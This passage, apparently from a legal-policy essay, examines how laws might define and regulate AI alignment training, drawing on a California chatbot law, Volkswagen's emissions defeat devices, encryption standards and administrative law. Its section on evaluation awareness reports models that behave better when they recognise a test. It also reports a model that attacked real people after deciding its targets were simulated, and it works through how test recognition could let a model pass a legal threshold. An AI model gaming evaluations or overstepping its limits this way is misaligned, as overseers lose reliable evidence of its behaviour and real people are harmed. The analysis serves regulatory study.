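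The enacted wording works best in these cases because anyone can read the chatbot's answer and the context without studying the company's motives or engagement figures. But it is narrower than the June draft in one way. If a 15-year-old wants to leave school and the chatbot replies, "You're right, school is only holding you back," it has validated a harmful plan without praising anyone. The draft could have covered that answer if it helped keep the teenager chatting and impaired their judgment, but the enacted clause on flattery probably does not. This gap is serious because agreement can do more harm than compliments. The committee's analysis cites a study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than people's answers did.

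### A duty that lasted eleven days

A broader rule in the August 17 version might have filled that gap. According to CalMatters, the rule required operators to ensure that a chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor". Covered harms included foreseeable physical harm and severe, foreseeable psychological harm. The rule did not depend on the company's purpose, its training method or any particular kind of sentence, so it could have applied to the answer about leaving school. But companies would have had to predict what a court would consider unreasonable, and the industry coalition already found the bill's definition of psychological harm nearly impossible to interpret.

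The legislature removed this duty on August 28, three days before the final votes. The enacted version instead requires an operator to assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and then to take reasonable steps against any risk "identified in the risk assessment". An operator that overlooks a risk may therefore avoid the duty to reduce it. Hacker and Holweg's consequence scanning has the same weakness. Independent audits should help, but existing operators have until January 2029 to complete the first one, and those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

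The August 28 amendments also removed a list of example safeguards: "model training, system prompt instructions, real-time prompt modification interventions" and equivalent measures. The list was open-ended, so removing it changes little. An operator can still use DPO, a steering vector or an output filter, as long as its measures are reasonable.

The word "reasonable" matters more, because no developer can guarantee that a language model will never produce a certain kind of sentence. Earlier drafts required "measures that prevent" the listed behaviors, and one provision would have made every offending output a separate violation. Under the enacted law, a single reply that overpraises a child's poem does not by itself put the operator in breach. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2025, which would have kept minors from using any chatbot foreseeably capable of specified harmful behaviors,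 because he feared that it could amount to a total ban.

Intent still affects the penalties. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm without proving that the company intended it. If an update like GPT-4o's made a chatbot flatter children after July 2027, a court could ask whether the company had tested for flattery before the release and how it responded to complaints. Those questions are much easier to answer than the question of what its engineers had hoped the model would learn from thumbs-up clicks.

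## Laws that test results: car emissions and AI evaluations

A law can avoid questions about both intent and training methods through performance-based regulation, which sets a result that a product has to achieve and leaves the method to the company. A statute on alignment might forbid the release of any model that gives dangerous instructions in more than 1 percent of a regulator's tests, whether its developer used RLHF, distillation or something new. Limits on car emissions have worked this way for decades. In their best-known failure, Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned on full emission controls only during testing.

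### When a results rule works

*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) uses the example of weeds beside a railroad. A loose rule might require the railroad to keep plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tight one might require a gap of at least three feet between the plants and the track. The railroad can mow, spray or lay gravel under either rule, but the tight rule is easier to check because an inspector can measure the gap with a tape measure.

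Such rules let companies look for the cheapest method, and they can accommodate new technology. US presidents of both parties have told agencies to prefer them, and international rules on technical standards also favor them. According to Coglianese and colleagues, they work best when officials can measure the result directly, for instance with a meter that runs all day in a factory chimney. They are harder to apply to rare disasters like a reactor meltdown, because officials have to predict the result instead of measuring it. A company may then interpret the predictions in its own favor, which a participant in the workshop behind their article called "legitimate self-delusion". Coglianese and colleagues looked for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule and found none.

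Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has since described more ways these rules fail in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). Companies still go to court over them, and some cheat. Others "teach to the test", meeting the letter of the standard without doing much for its purpose. Regulators can also measure one goal and forget another. American rules once required medicine bottles that children could not open, but adults struggled with them too, and some left the bottles open. Early air bags passed a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man, but killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents.

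A law that measured only how often a model refuses dangerous requests could have the same flaw. A developer could improve its score by training the model to refuse even a quarry engineer's ordinary questions about blasting.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

Governments limit cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, or NOx, which endanger health and contribute to smog. The limit was 0.07 grams per mile for Volkswagen's American diesels and 0.18 grams per kilometer for diesel cars under Europe's Euro 5 standard. Cars had to meet the limit in a laboratory test, in which a driver followed a fixed cycle of speeds while the wheels turned on rollers. Europe's cycle lasted about 20 minutes and imitated four city drives and one out-of-town drive, according to the Debrecen Sun. A fixed cycle is fair because every carmaker faces the same test and can run it in advance, but software can easily recognize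 it.

Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested from clues such as speed, running time and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. In a settlement with the US Department of Justice, the company admitted that the software could distinguish the federal test from road driving and disabled some emission controls on the road. Weaker controls saved fuel. The American Enterprise Institute explains that one common device, a NOx trap, needs regular injections of diesel that do not power the car.

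The discovery came from outside government. A nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on the road. In 2013 they put portable analyzers in the cars and drove five routes in California, through cities, on highways and up hills. On rollers in a state laboratory, both Volkswagens met the limit. The road results, which the researchers published in 2014, were very different:

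| Car | How it controls NOx | Road emissions compared with the US limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | NOx trap | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea solution added to the exhaust | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Urea solution added to the exhaust | Generally at or below the limit |

The Jetta therefore emitted about 1 to 2.5 grams per mile. The BMW's results made these figures much more significant by showing that a diesel could meet the limit on the same roads.

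On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act. Its notice covered about 499,000 cars, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Coalition Comments on In re Volkswagen Clean Diesel Marketing* (2016). Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesels worldwide had the software, as Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Loses Top EU Court Case in Diesel Scandal* reports.

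The EPA had seen something similar in truck engines from the 1990s. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes how the engines met the limits at the speeds and loads used in the test, then switched to a fuel-saving mode after some time on the open road. The trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of NOx, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The EPA sued the manufacturers in 1998, and they settled for $83 million. Regulators still relied on a predictable laboratory test after that, and they took nearly seven years to catch Volkswagen. Coglianese concludes in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) that a results rule can only work as well as the regulator can monitor results.

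### What counts as a defeat device

Lawmakers had foreseen that a carmaker might design a car to do well only on the emissions test, and they banned "defeat devices". US regulations define one as an auxiliary emission control device that makes the emission control system less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in "normal vehicle operation and use". The definition has exceptions, such as when the test already includes those conditions or the device protects the vehicle from damage.

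The EU's definition has the same phrase about normal use but also mentions purpose. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, an English judgment on diesel cars, Cockerill (2026) divides the definition into six elements. Put simply, a defeat device is a part of the design that senses temperature, speed or anything else "for the purpose of" changing how the emission controls work, and that makes them less effective in normal use.

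The law relied heavily on this definition because the emission limits for the cars in that case applied only in the laboratory. Without the ban on defeat devices, a manufacturer could have met every limit with a car that polluted heavily on the road.

The two halves of the definition, purpose and effect, can lead to different conclusions. Imagine a car that weakens its exhaust controls whenever the air is colder than 10°C. The European laboratory test took place at 20 to 30°C, so it would never detect this, although many Europeans drive in temperatures below 10°C for months. The manufacturer might say that the purpose is to protect the engine, but the effect is that the car pollutes more in ordinary winter driving.

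The EU's Court of Justice has tended to judge defeat devices by their effect. In 2020 it held that a device is a defeat device if it detects the approval test in order to improve the results, even if the emission controls occasionally work that well in normal use. The law firm Sidley (2021) notes that the Court also rejected preventing an engine from aging or clogging as an excuse. Agence Europe reports that in July 2022 the Court ruled that the software update Volkswagen had issued to fix its cars was itself a prohibited defeat device. The updated exhaust controls worked fully only between 15 and 33°C.

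In July 2026 England's High Court gave more weight to purpose. About 1.6 million owners had sued manufacturers over some 40 alleged defeat devices. Even on the owners' case, only about seven of these detected the test cycle. Lady Justice Cockerill ruled that a defeat device must sense something about the test and have the objective purpose of making the controls work better during it. Worse performance on the road was not enough. She thought the owners' reading would come close to outlawing every Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel, while under some of the manufacturers' arguments, they could have done almost anything as long as the car passed.

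She rejected nearly all the claims and declined to follow the 2022 ruling, so the same words now mean different things in Britain and the EU, according to Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026). The High Court refused the owners permission to appeal in October, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). Their lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal for permission directly, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026).

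A definition based purely on effect would not have won the case for the owners either. The High Court's summary of its judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), explains that most claims would have failed anyway, often because the owners had not proved that a device made the controls less effective. The experts had several ways to isolate the effect of one engine setting on NOx, and the judge found none of them entirely satisfactory.

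### Testing on the road

Europe also changed the test. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a drive on public roads as well as the laboratory cycle. A portable analyzer measures the exhaust during a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through the city, through the country and on the motorway. Traffic, weather and routes vary between drives, so a manufacturer can no longer pass by programming a car for one known sequence of speeds.

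In road tests, the Commission at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, or 0.168 grams per kilometer for a diesel with a limit of 0.08. It cut the multiple to 1.43 from 2020. The allowance gave carmakers time to adapt and made up for the lower precision of road-test equipment. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court agreed that the Commission had no power to loosen a limit set by the legislators. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case, so the ruling did not settle whether the Commission had that power. Legislators who let an agency update a test should therefore specify whether it may also change the pass mark.

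### Models that notice tests

A law that defined alignment by test results would have to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this ability in six models by training a simple classifier on each model's activations to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, all six classifiers scored above 0.7 at the best layer. The models therefore contain information that helps distinguish the two kinds of prompt, but this does not prove that they act on it.

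Newer models often mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

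A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter standard and counts only transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored it. The figure was 43 percent, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, and that is what a regulator would most need to know.

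Two experiments from November 2026 tried to measure the effect on behavior. The first, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat. The model cheated 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

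OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents handle warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. Surprisingly, all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. The models that most often guessed the wrong objective had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

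The experiments are easier to reconcile because the line in peralice's prompt mentioned behavior, which gave the model a clue about the objective as well as the fact of a test. A legal test could therefore pass a model that behaves badly in use or fail one that behaves well.

A hypothetical limit shows how large the first error could be. Suppose a law lets a model cheat in at most 10 percent of tests, and a model cheats 7 percent of the time when it believes it is in a test and 34 percent when it does not. If it recognizes a share *a* of the tests, the regulator will measure:

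> cheating rate in tests = 0.07a + 0.34(1 − a)

The model passes if it recognizes at least 89 percent of the tests. If it recognizes 96 percent, the regulator measures a rate of about 8 percent. If users' tasks never look like tests, the rate in real use is 34 percent, more than four times as high. The inputs come from different models and different tests, so the result is only an illustration, but the law would fail as the emissions limits did.

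### Where the comparison with cars fails

Someone at Volkswagen had to decide that the software should recognize the emissions test, but a language model could learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Its pre-training text may include papers about AI evaluations, and its later training may include exercises that resemble them. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which is the opposite of Volkswagen's aim.

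The scope of a ban on "defeat devices" for AI would therefore depend heavily on which court's reading the legislature copied. Under the English reading, a model could behave far worse in use than in tests without containing a defeat device, as long as nobody had intended the difference. Tennessee's bill had a similar gap. A definition based on effect would cover the model, but the word "device" suggests a part that an engineer could find and remove. A model's ability to recognize tests may be spread across billions of weights, and its effect would probably be harder to isolate than that of one engine setting.

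Sometimes, however, there is intent. A developer might train a model on a regulator's published tests just to improve its score, and the model might learn to behave well only in situations that resemble those tests. Another developer might measure a large gap between a model's behavior in tests and in use, then release the model without telling anyone. That developer didn't design the gap but knows about it. A law could reach both developers by making it an offense to conceal a known gap, which would be much easier to prove than a plan to deceive.

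Mistaking a real setting for a test also has different consequences for cars and AI models. If a Volkswagen's software had misclassified a road as the laboratory, the car would only have polluted less. In a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a software supply chain attack on real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

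Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. Any law based on results should include that rule, because otherwise a developer could dismiss a failed test by pointing to a sentence in which the model guessed it was in a simulation.

### Better tests, real use and reports on training

The simplest remedy is to vary the tests, as Europe did with road drives and American regulators did with crash dummies of different sizes. An AI regulator could keep its test cases secret, replace them often and build them from real tasks. It could also check them with the kind of classifier used in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* and discard cases that are too easy to tell from real use. But a developer can't prepare for a secret test, and two models that took different tests are hard to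 compare. That may be acceptable when the penalty for failing is a delay and more testing, but it would be unfair if the penalty were prison. New tests may also become easy to tell from real use within months, so the statute should leave their content to an agency.

Evidence from real use is closer to a road test. According to Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between how its models behave in tests and in use. A law could require every large developer to do the same and report the gap to a regulator, which could then set a maximum, much as the Commission did with its multiple of 2.1. Somebody would have to examine users' conversations, which would put their privacy at risk, and the company would control most of the data. The evidence would also arrive only after release. That is tolerable for flattery, which is common and usually does its damage slowly, but it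 is a poor way to learn whether a model will help someone build a weapon. For that risk, as for reactor meltdowns, regulators have to rely on prediction.

US emissions law also requires manufacturers to list their auxiliary emission controls when they apply for approval. When the government sued Daimler, the maker of Mercedes cars, it alleged undisclosed controls as well as defeat devices, according to the consent decree published by the EPA (2021). Leaving a control off the list can therefore be a violation in itself, without the regulator having to show that the control was built to cheat.

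The equivalent for AI would be a duty to report on training alongside the test results. A developer could have to disclose whether it had trained the model on the tests or close imitations of them, how it had measured evaluation awareness, and how much the model's behavior changed when it believed it was being tested. cheema's criticism of Anthropic suggests that even a developer that publishes a good deal may leave out that change in behavior. The law could also require a plan for detecting and reducing it. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, use the term "management-based regulation" for rules that require companies to plan how they will achieve a public goal, and they found that such rules could be effective in areas including food safety. Because the company writes the plans and reports, an outside auditor would have to check them against the training records.

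This duty would catch some problems that no test reveals, such as a model that performs well only because it was trained on the test. Unlike a rule that covers only results, it would also need a definition of training.

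## Technical standards: where named methods can be replaced

A statute can leave the definition of training to a separate technical standard. The statute states a function, such as keeping data secret, and the standard names the methods that currently perform it. When a method fails or a better one appears, an agency or standards body issues a new edition of the standard without changing the statute. Governments have dealt with cryptography this way for decades.

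### How an encryption method retires

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to protect its unclassified data. DES uses a 56-bit key, so an attacker has at most 2⁵⁶ keys to try, or about 72 quadrillion. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

By then the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency responsible for DES, had already asked cryptographers around the world for a successor. Experts spent about two years publicly trying to break the fifteen designs submitted. NIST chose a design by two Belgians and published it in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), whose shortest key has 128 bits. It withdrew DES in 2005. A law that required "DES encryption" would have obliged people to use a broken method until the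 legislature amended it. Requiring encryption "approved by NIST" would have avoided this problem, because the requirement would have moved to AES without an amendment.

NIST now publishes schedules for retiring algorithms. People may still use a "deprecated" algorithm at their own risk, but they may not protect new data with a "disallowed" one. Triple DES, which applies DES three times, became deprecated in 2019 and disallowed for new encryption after 2023, though people may still use it to read old files. A draft schedule from November 2024 would disallow today's most common digital signatures after 2035, because a large quantum computer could forge them.

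A standard on alignment training would need an allowance like the one for old files. A model trained with RLHF in 2024 may stay in use for years, so the entry for RLHF would have to remain after most developers had switched to other methods.

### Health records and the missing yearly update

In the HITECH Act of 2009, Congress required hospitals, insurers and others to notify patients after a breach of "unsecured" health information. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) decides what counts as secured. The methods HHS accepts must make the information "unusable, unreadable, or indecipherable" to unauthorized people. If a thief steals a laptop with patient records, the hospital doesn't have to notify anyone under this rule as long as it encrypted the records by an accepted method and the thief doesn't have the key.

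According to HHS's *Breach Notification Rule*, the department accepts only encryption and destruction as ways to secure health information. It defines even encryption by its function. HHS's *Guidance to Render Unsecured Protected Health Information Unusable, Unreadable, or Indecipherable* requires an algorithmic process that leaves "a low probability of assigning meaning" to the data without a secret process or key. The department relies on NIST publications for the technical detail. Congress wrote the purpose, the department chose the kinds of method, and NIST's cryptographers handle the algorithms.

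Congress gave the department 60 days to issue the first guidance and told it to update the guidance every year. If the department had missed the first deadline, a method would have counted as long as it performed the same function and an accredited standards organization had developed or endorsed it.

The Department of Health and Human Services published its guidance in April 2009 and updated it that August (HHS, 2009). Its summary of the rule mentions the first version and a reissue after public comment, but no yearly editions. A legislature may therefore order regular updates and not get them. The lack of them has probably done little harm to patients' privacy, because the functional definition of encryption covers AES and whatever replaces it. A list of training methods without a functional definition would go out of date much faster.

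### HAWK's withdrawal

NIST is also choosing new digital signatures that should withstand quantum computers. After 18 months of evaluation, it advanced nine candidates, including HAWK, to a third round, according to its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*.

On July 28, 2026, a researcher posted an attack on HAWK to NIST's public mailing list and credited it to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the HAWK team withdrew its candidate roughly 17 hours after the post, according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack roughly halves the "block size" an attacker needs to recover a working secret key.

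By a common rule of thumb, an attack with block size β takes about 2^(0.292β) steps, so halving the block size cuts the work by far more than half. An attack with a block size of 438 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, while one with half that block size takes about 2⁶⁴, which is 18 quintillion times fewer.

No legislature had to act. Eight other candidates remained, and any scheme NIST selects will join the existing signature standards instead of replacing them. But HAWK was an easy case because it was only a candidate. DES stayed an approved standard for almost seven years after a machine broke it in 1998, because banks and agencies had built it into their equipment.

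Cryptographers could check the attack on HAWK and quickly agree that the scheme was weaker than its designers had thought. No comparable demonstration would show that an alignment method such as DPO has failed, since people disagree about how a model should behave and about whether tests measure its behavior in use. Standards bodies can more easily record that developers have stopped using a method than certify that a method works.

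### Trade and drafting rules that favor performance

Governments and standards bodies have already agreed in general terms to leave room for new methods. Article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to write product regulations, wherever appropriate, "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics". A building code should therefore require a door that resists fire for 30 minutes rather than a steel door two inches thick.

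ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards bodies, include the same principle in their drafting directives. They also warn drafters not to leave out important features when writing performance requirements. Europe's emission limits had that flaw when they applied only in the laboratory. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies in Circular A-119 to use private consensus standards where practical, and to prefer those based on performance.

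These rules only weakly constrain a law about alignment training. The trade agreement covers goods, and a government could argue that a chatbot used over the internet is a service and so falls outside it. The words "wherever appropriate" also allow some design rules. A duty to disclose training methods fits the principle well enough, because the developer can still train its model however it likes.

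### ISO/IEC's vocabulary

ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, is the nearest thing to an international dictionary of AI. It came out in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. It has headings for reinforcement learning, transfer learning and retraining, but none for fine-tuning, human feedback or alignment. Its closest term for the work of human judges is data annotation, which means attaching descriptive information to data without changing the data. This definition is mechanism-based because it describes what an annotator does but not why.

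A draft amendment on generative AI describes alignment as "the endeavour of ensuring that AI system use and outcomes are aligned" with human values, expectations and objectives (ISO/IEC, 2025). The definition is purpose-based even though it mentions outcomes, because an endeavor that fails would still meet it. It is also partly circular, since it uses the word "aligned" to explain alignment.

The draft describes "safety alignment" as the part of alignment that implements "safeguards within the AI system and its use". That covers both refusal training and the classifiers Anthropic placed around Claude Fable 5, which don't change the model. Once the text is final, a court could use it to interpret "alignment" in the EU AI Act. The court would find a concept much broader than training, and would have to use the Act's words "model adaptations" to narrow it again.

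Both sentences are in the standard's explanatory chapters, not in its numbered list of definitions. The new definitions include "foundation model", "prompt" and "diffusion model", but not fine-tuning, feedback or alignment. The standard mentions fine-tuning when it explains retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies a model with relevant documents instead of fine-tuning or retraining it. A statute that used the definition of "fine-tuning" from the list in ISO/IEC 22989 would therefore refer to a definition that does not exist.

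### NIST's two kinds of fine-tuning

NIST's online glossary has two definitions of "fine-tuning". The first, from a publication on privacy, is a training step that starts from a pre-trained model and adds information specific to a task or domain. It mainly describes a mechanism. The second, from a report on attacks against AI systems, is the process of adapting a pre-trained model to perform specific tasks or specialize in a domain by training it further on task-specific data. It includes both a purpose and a mechanism, and describes the training as often supervised.

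Both definitions suit a hospital supplier that trains a model to read X-rays, but neither suits alignment training very well. If a developer uses DPO to make a chatbot friendlier on every subject, it has not taught the model a task or a domain. A regulator could call friendliness a task, but the developer could reasonably argue that it had done no fine-tuning.

NIST tells readers of its *Glossary* not to treat the definitions as "official" or "preferred" for any field, and to read each one in the context of its source. A legislator who copies an entry into a statute takes it out of that context and uses it for a purpose NIST did not write it for.

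### China's standards on training data

China issued three relevant standards on April 25, 2025, and they took effect that November. The code GB/T marks them as recommended, not mandatory, but officials use the main one, GB/T 45654, when they register and test chatbots that could influence public opinion.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) defines data annotation as "manually or automatically" applying information such as tags or categories to samples, based on the content of responses to prompts. It distinguishes functional annotation, which trains a model to complete specific tasks, from safety annotation, which trains it to give safer answers. A developer that replaces its crowd workers with an AI judge is still doing safety annotation, so the definition continues to apply despite one of the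 largest changes in the field since 2022.

The duties attached to the definition suit newer training methods less well. Annotators must take training and pass an assessment that covers the law. At least one auditor must review and approve every piece of safety data, while functional data needs only a manual sample from each batch. Reviewing every piece is workable for 10,000 comparisons by crowd workers. But if a model answers each of 10,000 prompts 16 times during reinforcement learning and an AI judge scores every answer, the developer has 160,000 scores to approve after one pass through the prompts. It would have a strong reason to classify the same data as functional. It could also argue that a score which exists only during a training run is not an annotation.

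The standard is more flexible about the training method itself. Developers must make safety one of the main measures of a model's quality during training, but "safety fine-tuning" is only an example of how to do so. The standard also sets an outcome-based requirement that at least 90 percent of sampled answers contain none of 31 listed risks. A companion rule requires the model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, which discourages developers from passing by refusing everything.

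Developers may also build a bank of risky test questions, use it to improve the model and then test again, which could amount to training on the test.

A purpose-based term also depends on what its drafters mean by the purpose. In drafts of the two companion standards, on annotation and on training data, "safety" included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule, according to CSET's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety* and *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. A country that borrowed the phrase "safety annotation" would need its own list of risks.

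The companion data standard, GB/T 45652, covers what its English title calls "pre-training and fine-tuning data". Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards* (2025) uses "optimisation training" instead of "fine-tuning", a broader term that would more naturally include reinforcement learning. The standard requires developers to classify this data and label it with details such as its source. These labels would help a regulator trace a set of comparisons, whatever training method used them.

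| Text | Term or requirement | What it turns on | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Data annotation | Attaching information without changing the data | Mechanism |
| ISO/IEC draft amendment (2025) | AI alignment | An endeavor to match human values and expectations | Purpose |
| ISO/IEC draft amendment (2025) | Safety alignment | Putting safeguards in the system and its use | Purpose |
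| NIST, privacy publication | Fine-tuning | A training step that adds information to a pre-trained model | Mainly mechanism |
| NIST, report on attacks | Fine-tuning | Further training to adapt a model to a task or domain | Purpose and mechanism |
| GB/T 45654 | Safety data annotation | Annotation used to make answers safer | Purpose |
| GB/T 45654 | 90 percent rule | Share of sampled answers without listed risks | Outcome |
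| GB/T 45652 | "Fine-tuning" or "optimization training" data | The stage of training that uses the data | Mainly mechanism |

### Which edition the law adopts

A law can give legal force to another document by referring to it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The reference can be fixed to one edition or follow the document as it changes. In GB/T 45654, a dated reference means only the edition cited, and an undated one means the latest edition with all its amendments. The standard's reference to a Chinese dictionary of security terms is undated, so a change to the dictionary can change the standard.

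American legislatures have less freedom to do this. They can adopt an existing edition, as Congress did when it referred to the version of UETA approved in 1999. Adopting future editions is riskier, because it lets somebody else change the law. Courts in several states, including Florida, have held that their legislatures may not do this. Federal courts have been more tolerant when the body making the changes is a government. In 1958 the Supreme Court let Congress apply future state criminal laws on federal land, but in 1936 it had struck down a law that let coal producers and miners set wages and hours for others in their industry.

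When a federal agency incorporates a standard into its regulations, the rules of the Office of the Federal Register limit the reference to the edition that the office approved, so the agency has to amend the regulation to adopt a newer one. A legislature can therefore avoid most of the constitutional risk by stating the function in the statute and having an agency adopt each new edition.

Even a fixed reference can be misread. The ISO/IEC vocabulary is sold in a Slovenian edition dated 2026, but its international text dates from 2022. A law that cited only "the 2026 edition" could make the definitions seem newer than they are.

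People must also be able to read a document that binds them. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards. When CSET translated the drafts of GB/T 45652 and GB/T 45674, it had not found a public copy of either final text. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that form part of EU law. A statute should rely on a standard for its definitions only if the standard is published for free.

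### What *Loper Bright* changed

For forty years, US federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best, though they may still learn from the agency's experience.

In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court recognized that Congress may expressly give an agency the authority to define a term or fill in the details of a law. A judge then checks whether the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned properly. Cavello and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that lawmakers "can no longer confer this responsibility" for definitions on agencies.

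Suppose a federal statute requires a report on "preference fine-tuning" but does not define it. If an agency decides that the term includes rubric scores from an AI judge, a court can disagree. If the statute instead covers training that shapes what a model does, refuses or values, "using methods the agency specifies by regulation", the court would ask whether rubric scoring fits that description and whether the agency explained its choice. The agency would probably win. Congress used this second approach for health records. Describing the training by what it does also helps answer the objection that Congress has delegated its power without guidance.

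An agency without such authority is in a weaker position than before. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial judges need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which contains the autodialer definition. A judge could therefore disagree with the FCC's view that the Act's rule on artificial voices covers AI-generated voices. *Loper Bright* does not bind state courts interpreting state laws, so the position of New York's Department of Financial Services under the RAISE Act depends on New York law.

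### Slow work, with industry in the room

Critics of this approach object that standards bodies are slow, and the ISO/IEC amendment's timeline supports them. The German project for it began in May 2024, the international vote closed in November 2025, and European publication of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) is forecast for March 2027. In those three years, developers adopted training with verifiable rewards and on-policy distillation for leading models. ISO/IEC registered a second amendment in October 2025, before voting on the first had closed.

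Other bodies work faster. China released a public draft of GB/T 45654 in May 2024 and finalized the standard less than a year later. Vassilev, presenting NIST's report on attacks, describes it as "maintained annually", although the editions listed so far are from 2023 and 2025. These times are shorter than the eight years Europe took to change its law on gene editing, but they are still long for alignment training. A statute should therefore let an agency add a method provisionally while the standards body works on its next edition.

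The second objection is that companies often help write the standards that will regulate them. Of the 41 organizations that drafted GB/T 45654, 23 were companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. These companies know how training works in practice, which outsiders often do not. But a company can propose a definition that covers its rivals' methods and leaves out its own, or duties that only a large firm can afford.

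Keeping companies out of standards work would not remove conflicts of interest, because governments have interests too. NIST withdrew a random number generator from its standards in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in it. The AES competition earned more trust because the designs were public and anyone could attack them. A standards body could do the same for alignment training by publishing each proposed definition with examples of what it covers, so outside engineers could look for methods it misses.

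Openness is not enough when the dispute is about values. Engineers can settle whether on-policy distillation changes a model's weights, and a standards committee is a good place to record the answer. Elected legislators should decide whether political criticism is a safety risk and which companies owe the public an explanation of their training. They should also decide what happens if the next edition of a standard is never published, as Congress did for the first guidance on health records.

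## One disclosure duty drafted five ways

Suppose a law requires any developer that releases a language model to the public to publish a description of the model's alignment training. The law's definition of "alignment training" then determines which developers must publish a description and what it must cover. The five definitions below are illustrations, and no legislature has proposed them.

### The drafts

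Draft 1 describes a mechanism:

> "Alignment training" means using reinforcement learning to adjust a model so that its outputs earn higher scores from a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which outputs judges prefer.

Draft 2 lists methods and adds a catch-all:

> "Alignment training" means supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback or from AI feedback, direct preference optimization, or any other similar technique.

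Draft 3 turns on purpose:

> "Alignment training" means any training a developer carries out to shape how a model behaves, including what it refuses and what it values, and not only to give it a new ability.

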